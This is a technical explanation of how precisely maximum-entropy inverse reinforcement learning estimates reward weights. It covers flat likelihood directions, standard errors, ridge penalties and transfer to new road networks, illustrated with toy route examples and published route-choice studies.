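Gradient descent, L-BFGS and Newton's method all search for the same maximum. If that maximum is unique, they reach the same weights when run for long enough, and those weights are equally uncertain whether the search took three steps or 459. If the maximum is not unique, the methods can stop at different weights, but *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) shows that these weights differ only along directions in the kernel of H.

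Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound on the error of any estimator, for deterministic transitions and an agent that behaves as the model assumes. They measure the squared error in the weights, weighted by the curvature. In the worst case over true weights near any given weight vector, this error exceeds a constant times βd/n with probability at least one half, where d is the number of features and n is the number of demonstrations. Preconditioning changes neither d nor n, so it does not lower the bound.

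A faster optimiser also removes the accidental shrinkage that a slow one causes, so the estimated weights may become larger and less stable after a switch from 50 gradient steps to L-BFGS. An analyst who wants the shrinkage can add an explicit penalty and report its size.

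## How small changes in the data move the estimated weights

The maximum-likelihood weights depend on the demonstrations only through the average feature counts φ̂. Another sample of trips by the same driver would give slightly different averages, and the likelihood's curvature determines how far the weights would move in response.

### From feature averages to weights

At the best-fitting weights, the model's expected counts equal the recorded averages. If the averages change by a small amount Δφ̂, the weights must change by some Δθ that restores the equality. H is the rate at which the expected counts change with the weights, so HΔθ ≈ Δφ̂, or

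Δθ ≈ H⁻¹Δφ̂.

Under this rule, the change in the estimated weights along an eigenvector of H equals the change in the averages along that eigenvector, divided by its eigenvalue λ. The rule also holds for the causal-entropy loss, using the H of that loss.

Suppose an analyst has 100 trips on the four routes, 25 on each. The averages are (2, 2) and the fitted weights are (0, 0). The table shows what happens if five of the trips use a different route:

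| Change | New averages | Weights from the rule | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trips move from D to C | (2.01, 1.99) | (1, −1) | (1.003, −1.003) |
| Five trips move from B to A | (2.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.100, 0.100) |

The exact weights have a simple formula here. At weights (t, −t), the model's expected length exceeds its expected time by 0.2 tanh(0.1t), so a difference of 0.02 requires t = 1.003. At weights (t, t), the expected sum of length and time exceeds 4 by 2 tanh(t), so an excess of 0.2 requires t = 0.100.

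Moving five trips from D to C changes the averages a tenth as much as moving five from B to A, but it changes the weights ten times as much. For the same change in the averages, the weights therefore move 100 times as far along the flat direction, and this ratio is the condition number κ. Changes of this size are common. In 100 trips by an indifferent driver, the trip counts for C and D differ by ten or more about 18 per cent of the time, as do those for A and B. Moving even one trip from D to C changes each weight by 0.2.

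The rule is less accurate when the policy is predictable, because H then changes quickly with the weights. For 99 river-road trips out of 100, the fitted weight is 4.60 and H is 0.0099. If the count drops to 98, the weight should fall by 1.01 according to the rule, but it falls by 0.70, to 3.89. If the count rises to 100, the weight should increase by 1.01, but the estimate becomes infinite.

### Standard errors along flat and steep directions

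Although the rule divides by λ, sampling noise in the weights grows more slowly than 1/λ, because the feature counts vary little from trip to trip along a flat direction, which makes their average more precise there. With deterministic transitions, a fixed start, β = 1 and a driver who behaves as the model assumes, the counts have variance λ along an eigenvector of H. Their average over n trips has a standard deviation of √(λ/n), so dividing by λ gives the weights a standard error of 1/√(λn) in that direction.

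| Direction | λ | Noise in the averages, n = 100 | Standard error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

These figures are distances along each direction. The covariance matrix of the separate weights is H⁻¹/n, which has 0.505 on the diagonal and −0.495 off it. Each weight therefore has a standard error of 0.71, and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.98. If sampling noise makes the weight on length too high, it almost always makes the weight on time too low by nearly the same amount. The standard error is 0.14 for the sum of the two weights and 1.41 for their difference.

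If the analyst already knew the weight on time, the standard error of the weight on length would be 0.14 instead of 0.71. The ratio of the two variances, called the variance inflation factor, is 25.5. For two features with correlation ρ, it equals 1/(1 − ρ²). With both weights unknown, the analyst would need about 2,550 trips to reduce the standard error to 0.14. Unlike κ, the variance inflation factor does not depend on the features' units, so it measures collinearity separately from differences in scale.

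Leaving out one of the features also reduces the standard error, but it changes what the remaining weight means. Suppose a driver minds only time, so the true weights on length and time are (0, −1). An analyst who leaves out time would estimate a weight of about −0.98 on length, and the small standard error would make it look well established that the driver strongly dislikes distance.

### When the noise does not match the curvature

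The standard errors above assume that the recorded counts have the same covariance as the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general large-sample result for the causal-entropy loss, in which the estimated weights have covariance

H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

G is the covariance of feature counts across the demonstrator's trajectories, and an analyst can estimate it from the recorded trips. If the demonstrator follows the model and the environment adds no randomness, G equals βH and the formula reduces to βH⁻¹/n.

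The distinction matters when the model is wrong. For the driver who uses only C and D, each half the time, the fitted weights are still (0, 0), so H alone would give standard errors of 1.0 along (1, −1) and 0.1 along (1, 1) for 100 trips. The full formula gives 1.41 and zero, respectively. The second is zero because length and time add up to 4 on every trip, so the average of their sum never varies.

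Random transitions also make G larger than βH, because G includes the dynamics variance and H does not. In the example of one choice followed by a random +1 or −1, G is 1.25 and H is 0.25. With 100 demonstrations, matching feature averages gives a standard error of √(1.25/100)/0.25, or 0.45. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions gives 1/√(100 × 0.25), or 0.2, because that likelihood does not depend on the random +1 or −1. Feature matching therefore needs five times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

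A little chance variation in the data can move the estimated weights much further when features are collinear. Suppose traffic adds a random delay to each of the driver's trips, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, whichever route the driver takes. The average recorded time over 100 trips then has an extra error of about 0.05. This error is independent of the driver's choices, so it is no smaller along the flat direction than a random error in any other feature average would be. The standard error of each weight rises from 0.71 to about 2.6. It would stay at 0.71 if the analyst maximized the likelihood of the recorded actions, or matched features using the expected time for each route instead of the recorded times.

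### Effective dimension

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarise these effects in a single number, the effective dimension:

d_eff = tr(GH⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Along each eigenvector of H, it takes the variance of the recorded counts, divides by the curvature, and adds up the results. For the four routes without delays, each direction contributes 1, so d_eff is 2. In general, a demonstrator who follows the model has an effective dimension of βm plus tr(ΣH⁻¹), where m is the number of features and Σ is the dynamics variance. The traffic delays raise d_eff from 2 to 14.6.

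When n is large, the estimate's excess loss averages d_eff/(2n), where d_eff is the effective dimension, and its squared error in the Hessian norm averages d_eff/n. The squared Hessian norm of an error Δθ is Δθ′HΔθ, so errors along flat directions count for less. With 100 trips and no delays, the average squared error in this norm is 0.02, and each direction contributes half.

The ordinary squared error, which counts all directions equally, would average 1.01, nearly all of it from the flat direction. If the lengths and times of C and D differed from 2 by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ordinary squared error would rise to about 100, but the squared error in the Hessian norm would stay at 0.02. The individual weights can therefore be inaccurate even when the error in the Hessian norm is small.

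### Bounds for a finite number of demonstrations

The large-sample formula leaves open how many demonstrations are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour answer this with an upper bound for the causal-entropy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in the Hessian norm is at most a constant times

d_eff log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λ_min n²),

where B here bounds the length of the feature-count vector and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The bound does not require the demonstrator to follow the model. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, it measures the distance to the weights that would fit best with unlimited data.

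The first part of the proof turns the rule Δθ ≈ H⁻¹Δφ̂ into an inequality. Within the region where H changes by at most a factor of e, the error in the weights, measured in the Hessian norm, is at most 1.58 times the error in the feature averages, measured in the H⁻¹ norm. Moving five trips from D to C and moving five from B to A each change the feature averages by 0.141 in the H⁻¹ norm. The second part shows that the recorded averages are probably close to their true values in that norm.

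The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, affects how many demonstrations the bound requires, although it does not appear in the leading term. The required number grows at least as fast as 1/λ_min, because the estimate has to land in the region where H is nearly constant. For the four routes, the constants in the proof require about 118,000 trips at 95 per cent confidence. Beyond that, the bound limits the squared error to about 90/n, whereas the large-sample approximation gives 6/n at the same confidence. The approximation is therefore better for planning a study, and the bound mainly establishes how the error depends on n and d_eff. A second version of the bound has no minimum number of trips, but its constant is much larger, about 1,300 times as large if the analyst limits the weight vector to a length of 10.

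Earlier results for IRL either gave the slower rate of 1/√n for the excess loss or required demonstrations that cover all states well. A squared error that falls as 1/n corresponds to standard errors that fall as 1/√n, as in ordinary regression.

To prove the lower bound given earlier for deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose at least 8^m weight vectors close together, where m is the number of features. The vectors are far enough apart that an accurate estimator could identify which one produced the data, but they produce such similar behaviour that n demonstrations do not contain enough information to do so reliably. This gives the bound of cβm/n on the squared error, so no estimator can converge faster than 1/n. Knowing roughly where the true weights are does not help, because the argument works in any small neighbourhood once n is large enough.

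The constant c in this proof is only about 0.00014, so the lower bound is far below the errors an analyst would see. Apart from logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds depend on n and m in the same way. With random transitions, this dependence can also differ, because d_eff can be much larger than βm. The likelihood of the recorded actions has the smaller effective dimension m, which corresponds to βm on the scale of the causal-entropy loss. However, this likelihood may not be concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run in this case.

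### Errors that more data does not remove

Some errors in the feature averages do not shrink as the analyst records more trips. Suppose the driver's GPS device overstates distances by 0.7 per cent, while the model uses correct lengths from a map. For an indifferent driver, the recorded averages approach (2.014, 2) and the estimated weights approach (0.71, −0.69). An error of about 0.01 in the averages along the flat direction thus moves the weights by about 1 in that direction. If the map also overstated distances by 0.7 per cent, the only effect would be a slightly different unit of length.

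With β = 1, the three sources of error have these effects along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ:

| Source | Error in the averages | Error in the weights | Shrinks with more trips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's random choices | √(λ/n) | 1/√(λn) | Yes |
| Chance in the environment, with standard deviation s | s/√n | s/(λ√n) | Yes |
| A fixed error ε | ε | ε/λ | No |

A wrong model of the transitions can also cause an error that more data does not reduce. Suppose a road closure diverts one in five drivers who choose D onto C, and the analyst's model omits the closure. An indifferent driver then ends up on C in 30 per cent of trips and on D in 20 per cent, so the estimate approaches (1.003, −1.003). With 10,000 trips, the standard error along the flat direction is only 0.1, so the estimate is 14 standard errors from the true weights and the analyst wrongly becomes confident that drivers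 prefer C to D.

Leaving out a feature has a similar effect. If an otherwise indifferent driver values a toll on route D at −0.4, and the analyst does not include tolls, the estimated weights approach (0.90, −0.90).

The 2008 trajectory model introduces another systematic error by giving lucky outcomes too much probability, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) also describes. In the earlier example, this error moved the estimate from 1 to 0.19 even though the likelihood was sharply curved. High curvature limits how much the rule amplifies an error, but a large enough error can still move the estimate substantially.

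Approximate planning causes errors in the model's expected counts rather than in the recorded ones. If the planner's expected counts are wrong by ε, the optimiser stops when these wrong counts match φ̂, which moves the weights by about −H⁻¹ε. To keep the resulting weight error below 0.1 along the driver's flat direction, the planner has to be accurate to 0.001 in that direction. Approximations are common because exact planning is slow. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) compare maximum causal entropy IRL with related methods from economics and trace key differences between them to an approximation of the soft value function that makes some of the methods more efficient.

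In a simulation by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, systematic error overtook random error as the number of demonstrations grew. They estimated the value of a fixed policy from demonstrations, using flexible statistical models for the agent's behaviour and the quantities that depend on the transitions. As the number of demonstrations rose from 2,500 to 10,000, the standard deviation of the uncorrected estimate fell from 0.111 to 0.048, but its bias rose from 0.046 to 0.082. Correcting for the first-order effect of errors in the fitted models reduced the bias at 10,000 demonstrations to 0.014. These figures describe errors in a policy's value, so they do not measure how much a flat direction would amplify the same errors in the weights.

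Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of illness among employed people, who chose each day whether to work and whether to see a physician. The method treats the discount factor, which sets how much people value future rewards, as known. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying home and seeing a physician at the start of an illness was −1.56 (95 per cent interval −1.99 to −1.13), relative to working without a visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate was −0.40. The interval at 0.90 covers only sampling error, so it does not reflect this sensitivity to the discount factor.

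### Exact and approximate inference

Snoswell and colleagues use an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability to prove that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision are inexact. The trajectory model predicts more visits to states with higher rewards, but both algorithms calculate equal expected visits to all states, whatever the reward. The gradient they compute is therefore the same at every set of weights, so the search cannot find the maximum.

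The agent cannot influence where it goes in this environment, so the visits would actually be equal. The algorithms do not match the trajectory model, but that model does not describe the agent accurately either.

Snoswell and colleagues then compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 states in which moves have random outcomes. They gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations and repeated the experiment 50 times. To score a learned reward, they found the best policy for it, measured how much worse it did than the truly best policy from each starting state, and added up the differences.

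| Algorithm | Error in policy value | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.78 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. The 2008 algorithm's policy error hardly varied between repeats, which suggests a systematic error rather than sampling noise. The log-likelihoods differ by at least 200, or 4 per demonstration if they are totals. Flat directions cannot explain most of this difference, because moving the driver's weights by 1 along the flat direction lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.005 per demonstration. The approximate gradients must also have produced large errors in directions that the data determine well.

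The exact algorithm also had a systematic error. Its policy error on FrozenLake levelled off above zero as the number of demonstrations grew. Snoswell and colleagues found that the demonstrator reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes, and that the error fell to zero when they kept only successful episodes. This is consistent with the trajectory model overestimating the chance of favourable random transitions.

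They also compared the algorithms on taxi trips in Porto, using 13,551 trips for fitting and 5,808 for testing. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm did much worse than predicting the shortest route, with its routes matching about a tenth as much of the distance driven. The 14 features were metres driven, broken down by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll status. As in the Pittsburgh study, these four groups of features all have the same total on any route, so at least three directions are exactly flat, and even the exact algorithm cannot determine all the weights. The comparison scores predicted routes, so it does not measure the error in the weights.

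### What a ridge penalty changes

The penalty of α/2 times the squared length of θ, which early stopping resembles, is called a ridge penalty. It adds α to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, so the perturbation rule becomes

Δθ ≈ (H + αI)⁻¹Δφ̂.

With α = 0.01, the curvature along the driver's flat direction doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, while the curvature along (1, 1) rises only from 1 to 1.01. Moving five trips from D to C now shifts the weights to (0.50, −0.50) instead of (1.003, −1.003). Moving five trips from B to A still shifts them to about (0.10, 0.10). For 100 trips, the standard error along the flat direction falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

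In exchange, the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero. If the true weights have a component of size w along an eigenvector, the expected squared error in that direction is approximately

(λ/n + α²w²)/(λ + α)².

This is smallest at α = 1/(nw²) for every λ. The analyst does not know w, so choosing the best penalty requires guessing the size of the true weights.

For a driver with true weights (−1, 0), w² is 0.5 along the flat direction, so the best penalty in that direction for 100 trips is α = 0.02. It reduces the typical error there from 1.13 to 0.60. But even if the recorded averages exactly matched the driver's true averages, the penalised estimate would be (−0.63, −0.35), which falsely implies that the driver dislikes delay, as early stopping did.

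The standard error of the penalised estimate along the flat direction is 0.32, which does not include the shrinkage of 0.51. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would therefore contain the true value about 64 per cent of the time instead of 95. The penalty also depends on the units of the features, because measuring a feature in larger units makes its weight larger and the penalty on it stronger. Standardising the features first avoids this.

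A ridge penalty also limits the effect of systematic errors. With α = 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the averages along the driver's flat direction moves the weights by 0.33, compared with 1 without the penalty. But a penalty chosen to balance sampling noise against shrinkage gets weaker as the number of trips grows. For 10,000 trips the best α is 0.0002, and the same error moves the weights by 0.98.

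## Standard errors and unstable weights in published studies

Transport researchers fit models to recorded trips using almost the same likelihood as maximum-entropy IRL, and they often publish standard errors with the weights. Few studies report the curvature matrix or the full covariance matrix, so readers usually have to judge flatness from the standard errors alone.

### The recursive logit model

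Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, modelled a route as a series of choices between road links. At each junction, the driver takes the link with the highest sum of its utility, the value of continuing from there, and a random term the analyst cannot observe. If the random terms are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, the driver's choices follow the soft-optimal policy, with the scale μ of the random terms as the temperature. When we multiply the choice probabilities along a route, the values of continuing cancel except the one at the origin, so the probability of the whole route is proportional to exp(v/μ), where v is the route's total utility (*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, 2025).

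With utilities that are linear in the features and μ fixed at 1, recursive logit is the trajectory model, and its curvature is the covariance of feature counts. Each origin-destination pair has its own Z. In recursive logit, choices look random because the driver responds to things the analyst cannot see, whereas maximum-entropy IRL makes no assumption about the cause of the randomness. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review, accepts the entropy-based reading only under matching assumptions about utilities and transitions.

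### Car trips in Borlänge

Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, fitted the model to 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, using the same data as the 2013 paper. The network has 7,459 links, and the trips cover 1,420 pairs of origin and destination. The features are travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. A second version adds link size, a correction for routes that share roads. Standard errors are in brackets:

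| Feature | Without link size | With link size |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −2.494 (0.098) | −3.060 (0.103) |
| Left turns | −0.933 (0.030) | −1.057 (0.029) |
| Number of links | −0.411 (0.013) | −0.353 (0.011) |
| U-turns | −4.459 (0.114) | −4.531 (0.126) |
| Link size | – | −0.227 (0.013) |
| Total log-likelihood | −6,303.9 | −6,045.6 |

These standard errors limit how flat the likelihood can be. Their squares are the diagonal entries of the weights' covariance matrix, and the diagonal entries of a matrix sum to the same total as its eigenvalues. In the first version, the standard error in any direction therefore cannot exceed the square root of that sum, 0.154, so no combination of the four weights is badly determined in these units.

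But readers cannot tell from the table how much collinearity has enlarged each error, or how precisely the data determine a ratio of weights. The first version implies that a driver dislikes one extra link and 0.165 extra units of travel time equally. The standard error of this ratio could be from 0.8 to 7.1 per cent of its value, depending on the correlation between the two estimates. If slower routes also tend to have more links, the correlation is probably negative and the error is near the upper end. Mai and colleagues' optimiser approximated the Hessian from the scores of individual trips, so it already produced an estimate of the missing matrix.

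Adding link size moves the travel-time weight by 0.57, nearly six times its original standard error. It also cuts the value of avoiding a link to 0.115 units of travel time. This instability comes mainly from the choice of features. The single extra weight raises the log-likelihood by 258, whereas a move along a flat direction would leave it almost unchanged.

Mai and colleagues' own model lets μ vary between links. With link size included, μ averages 0.78, and the weights are 27 to 37 per cent smaller than in the ordinary model. Much of this reduction is a change of scale rather than preference, because behaviour depends on the weights only relative to μ. Although the travel-time weight is smaller, its standard error rises to 0.145. Mai and colleagues warn that the link-size weight and the scale parameters are estimated from the same variation in the data, which could make them hard to separate,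 but they report no such problem in Borlänge.

They also refitted the models on 40 random selections of 80 per cent of the trips and describe the estimates as stable, but they report the prediction error for these samples, not the spread of the weights. That spread would have understated the sampling error, because any two of the samples share most of their trips. Estimates from random 80 per cent subsamples vary only about half as much as estimates from entirely new samples of the full size.

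### Repeated trips by the same people

*Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) is a recent successor that uses a different model but reports estimation errors in unusual detail. It assumes that a traveller's expected use of each link minimises its cost plus a convex penalty. Unlike the maximum-entropy model, this model can give a poor route a probability of exactly zero, and a single recorded trip on such a route makes the likelihood zero. In the paper's simulations, maximum likelihood failed in a quarter of samples of 200 trips and in every sample of 10,000 or more. The paper instead estimates the weights by repeated regression.

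Fosgerau and colleagues explain that the weights may not be identifiable if nearly every trip has only one route in use, or if the attributes are collinear across the available routes, for instance if travel time is everywhere proportional to distance.

Their data come from the control periods of a Danish road-pricing experiment in 2024 and 2025, with 18,019 trips by 574 people on a network of 98,503 links. The weights below are costs, so they are positive:

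| Feature | Weight | Error if trips are independent | Error grouped by traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (km) | 1.460 | 0.047 | 0.230 |
| Measured travel time (min) | 1.895 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| Free-flow travel time (min) | 2.393 | 0.045 | 0.163 |
| Urban junctions | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The last column allows for similarity between trips by the same traveller. For the length weight, it implies that the 18,019 trips carry about as much information as 750 independent ones. Both columns use the same curvature and differ only in the noise estimate, which in the last column includes the covariance between trips by the same traveller.

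Fosgerau and colleagues also simulated 500 travellers who each repeated one habitual route 20 times. The estimates remained unbiased, but 95 per cent intervals that treated the trips as independent contained the true weights only about a third of the time. Grouping the trips by traveller raised this coverage to between 93 and 94 per cent.

The standard errors matter most when the analyst interprets the weights. Fosgerau and colleagues convert the ratio of the time and length weights into a value of travel time, using a driving cost of 2.83 kroner per kilometre. The estimates in the table give about 220 kroner an hour. The standard error of this figure could be anywhere from 24 to 45 kroner, based on the grouped errors alone. It would be highest if the two estimates were strongly negatively correlated, as they are when length and time are collinear.

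A second version gives people with above-average incomes their own length weight, 1.05, compared with 1.46 for everyone else. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, they differ by 4.7 standard errors when we treat trips as independent, but by only about one when we group trips by traveller. The shared time weights probably make the estimates positively correlated, which would reduce the standard error of the difference. With trips grouped by traveller, the correlation would have to reach about 0.76 for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The income groups may well differ, but these figures don't establish it.

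A feature's weight can also depend on how the feature is defined. The weight on free-flow time is about a quarter larger than the weight on measured time, which Fosgerau and colleagues attribute to free-flow figures understating the time people actually spend. *Route choice behaviour and travel information in a congested network* compares recursive models fitted with fixed travel times and with times that change over the day, and the interpretation of the estimates differs substantially between the two.

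### Cyclists in Amsterdam

Koch and Dugundji (2021), in *Limitations of Recursive Logit for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bicycle Route Choice*, studied about 29,700 bicycle trips in and around Amsterdam. They first fitted an ordinary logit model that compares each recorded route with a set of computer-generated alternatives. Because some features were highly correlated, they dropped the two middle levels of traffic noise out of four, and they kept the number of traffic signals but dropped their frequency. They did not report a curvature matrix or a condition number.

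In this model, the weight on length is +0.00186 per metre, with a t statistic of 62. This implies that a cyclist choosing between two otherwise identical routes is more than six times as likely to take the one that is a kilometre longer. Koch and Dugundji take the results to mean that cyclists will travel further for nicer and safer routes, but the model already has separate weights for greenery, water and cycleways. The standard error is too small for a flat likelihood to explain the positive weight. Missing features or unrealistic alternative routes are more likely explanations, and Koch and Dugundji note that route generators can bias the estimates. The data provider removed the cyclists' identities, so nobody can cluster the standard errors by cyclist.

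They then tried recursive logit on the whole city, on the centre alone and on a network without footpaths, but got no plausible estimates. With travel time as the only feature and no more than 40 links per trip, they could compute a valid likelihood only for weights between about −18 and −21. Their first attempts at maximum-entropy IRL also produced numerical overflows.

These failures have a different cause from flatness, although they look like extreme instability. A network with loops has infinitely many routes, so Z can be infinite. Suppose two loops lead back to the same junction, each with a total reward of r. There are 2ᵏ ways to go round k times, and together they contribute (2eʳ)ᵏ to Z. The sum over all k is finite only if r is below −0.69. Just below that limit, the number of loops varies greatly between trips, so the curvature is very large. If the rewards are much more negative,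 the probabilities of long routes become too small for the computer to represent.

*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* describes a similar failure with simulated trips on a benchmark network of 24 nodes and 76 links. The ordinary model could not be fitted, but limiting the number of links in a route made the likelihood computable.

The clearest sign of a flat direction in Koch and Dugundji's study comes from a toy example with 13 routes on a grid of 625 intersections. The fitted weights were −1.54467129 on distance and −2.04467129 on intersections passed, a difference of exactly 0.5. Every segment has length one, so distance and intersections passed rise together on every route, and the gap of 0.5 is probably left over from the starting weights.

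The weight on leftward moves in the same example was −81. We would expect this if none of the 13 routes moved left, because the weight would then have no finite estimate. Koch and Dugundji built the grid to test what happens when one link has a positive utility, and the solver failed.

### Drivers at traffic lights

In driving studies, the features are often linked by their definitions. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* fits maximum-entropy IRL to vehicle trajectories from Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. The full dataset covers 30 minutes and has positions recorded ten times a second. The features include the squared gap between speed and the speed limit, squared acceleration, and the inverse square of the headway, which for a moving car is the distance to the car in front divided by speed.

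At a given distance from the car in front, a higher speed below the limit reduces the speed penalty but increases the headway penalty. With a limit of 15 metres a second and a distance of 20 metres, speeding up from 10 to 12 metres a second lowers the speed penalty from 25 to 9 and raises the headway penalty from 0.25 to 0.36. The analyst could increase both weights in the right proportion without changing which of these speeds the driver prefers. Lateral acceleration, which is calculated from acceleration and heading, is another overlapping feature. If the heading stayed constant, it would be an exact multiple of squared acceleration.

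The study scales the features to equal magnitude, which does not remove these links. It also keeps each weight positive by writing it as e^η and searching over η. Near an interior maximum, the curvature in η is the curvature in the weight multiplied by the weight squared, so a weight of 0.01 reduces the curvature by a factor of 10,000, regardless of how the features are correlated. To compute the gradient, the study approximates the model's feature expectations using only the most likely trajectory. One trajectory has no variance, so this approximation gives no estimate of H.

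The model represents differences between drivers with one number, λ. It multiplies the weights on speed and stopping position by λ, and the weight on acceleration by 1 − λ. The algorithm picks the λ whose predicted path is closest to the driver's path so far. A driver who differs from the average only in preferred headway will still get a different λ, because the headway weight is the same for everyone. The values of λ therefore can't show whether the separate weights are stable from one driver to the next. The main results are about prediction, with an average position error of 0.85 metres.

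### Suspected correlations

Some researchers mention correlated features only as a possible explanation for a poor result. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) used the state variables, their squares and their products as features in simulated control tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the reward learned from all these features produced a policy that scored 115, compared with 455 for a selected subset. They suggest noise or spurious correlations as the cause, but the comparison does not measure either. Because the tasks were simulated, the results also don't measure differences between people.

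Baimukashev and colleagues select features by ranking each one separately on how well it predicts the estimated log-probability of a trajectory. Two nearly identical features would both rank highly, so the method can keep both. In the standard version of their pendulum task, the state includes the sine and cosine of the angle, whose squares add up to one at every step. With episodes of fixed length, the likelihood for the full feature set is therefore exactly flat in one direction. The fitted weights keep a random component along that direction because they start from random values. The full set still scored −221 on this task, almost the same as the selected subset's −217.

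## Effects on predicted behaviour in the same and in new environments

Weights that are far from the truth can often still predict a driver's routes well. When five of the indifferent driver's 100 trips move from route D to route C, the estimate shifts from (0, 0) to (1.003, −1.003), which describes someone who likes distance and dislikes delay. On the four routes in the data, these weights give A and B a probability of 0.2475 each, C 0.3025 and D 0.2025. The true probabilities are all 0.25, so every prediction is within about five percentage points of the truth.

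### Weight errors and prediction errors

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one. It is the average, over the driver's actual trips, of the log of the true probability minus the log of the fitted probability. For true weights θ* and fitted weights θ, the trajectory model gives

D = log Z(θ) − log Z(θ*) − (θ − θ*) · E_θ*[φ(τ)].

D is zero when θ = θ*. Its gradient with respect to θ is E_θ[φ] − E_θ*[φ], which is also zero there, and its matrix of second derivatives is H. If Δ is the error θ − θ*, then for small errors

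D ≈ ½ Δ′HΔ,

which is half the squared weight error measured in the Hessian norm. For the weights (1.003, −1.003), this approximation gives 0.01007 nats and the exact divergence is 0.01005.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for the causal-entropy loss that allows random transitions, with D of order Δ′HΔ/β. It holds as long as H changes by at most a factor of e between the two sets of weights. Within that region, averaging over the other distribution changes the divergence by at most a constant factor.

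The prediction error does not depend on κ. With deterministic transitions, a fixed start, β = 1 and a driver who follows the model, the weight error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has variance 1/(λn). The divergence multiplies this variance by λ/2, so every direction, steep or flat, contributes 1/(2n). For m weights, the expected divergence is therefore about m/(2n). With two weights and 100 trips, that is 0.01 nats, whether κ is 100 or 10,000.

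This cancellation requires the noise in the feature averages to shrink along with the curvature, but the noise from the random traffic delays described earlier does not. The delays raise the effective dimension from 2 to 14.6, which raises the expected divergence from 0.01 to 0.073 nats. If C and D differed from 2 by only 0.01, then about 70 per cent of the time the same delays would put the recorded averages outside the range the model can match, and no finite weights would fit.

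A fixed error of ε in the averages along an eigenvector also moves the weights, by about ε/λ, which adds ε²/(2λ) to the divergence. The GPS device that overstates distances by 0.7 per cent adds only about 0.005 nats on the original routes, but on the version where C and D differ from 2 by 0.01, it would make the model predict that an indifferent driver takes C on 72 per cent of trips. A flat direction is harmless for prediction on the same roads when the only errors come from the driver's own random choices, but not in general.

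### Redefining the features

A change of features also shows that κ cannot matter for an exact fit. Suppose an analyst replaces the feature vector φ with Mφ, where M is any invertible matrix. If the weights change from θ to (M′)⁻¹θ, every trajectory keeps the same reward and probability. The two versions of the model can therefore produce exactly the same distributions, so the same distribution maximises the likelihood in both.

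The earlier replacement of length and time with their sum and ten times their difference is a change of this kind. It reduces κ from 100 to 1, but an unpenalised maximum-likelihood fit predicts the same route probabilities with either pair of features.

Penalties break this invariance because they depend on the size of the weights. With five trips moved from D to C, the unpenalised fit gives C a probability of 30.25 per cent with either set of features. A ridge penalty of α = 0.01 lowers this to 27.6 per cent when the features are length and time, but only to 30.2 per cent when they are the sum and the scaled difference. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, as does restricting the weights to a ball that excludes the best fit. Two analysts who use equivalent features and the same penalty can therefore make different predictions from the same data.

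### The same weights on other roads

Suppose the analyst uses the weights (1.003, −1.003) to predict the same driver's choices in another town. Routes A and B are as before, but C is long and fast and D is short and slow, so C differs from the average by (1, −1) and D by (−1, 1).

| Route | Length | Time | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
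| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.777 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The driver is still indifferent, so the true probabilities have not changed, but the predicted ones have because the difference in reward between C and D has risen from 0.4 to 4.0. The divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one rises from 0.010 to 0.873 nats. Although the model matched the average length and time on the old roads, on the new ones it predicts an average length of 2.76 and an average time of 1.24, when both should be 2.

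Sampling error in the steep direction does much less damage. Moving five trips from B to A shifts the weights to (0.1, 0.1), which also raises the divergence on the old roads to 0.010 nats. The divergence on the new roads is the same.

The analyst could have discovered this sensitivity without any trips from the new town. With 100 trips and average counts of (2, 2), the weights along the ridge within 1.96 standard errors of (0, 0) give C between 19 and 32 per cent of trips on the old roads, but between 0.3 and 89 per cent on the new roads.

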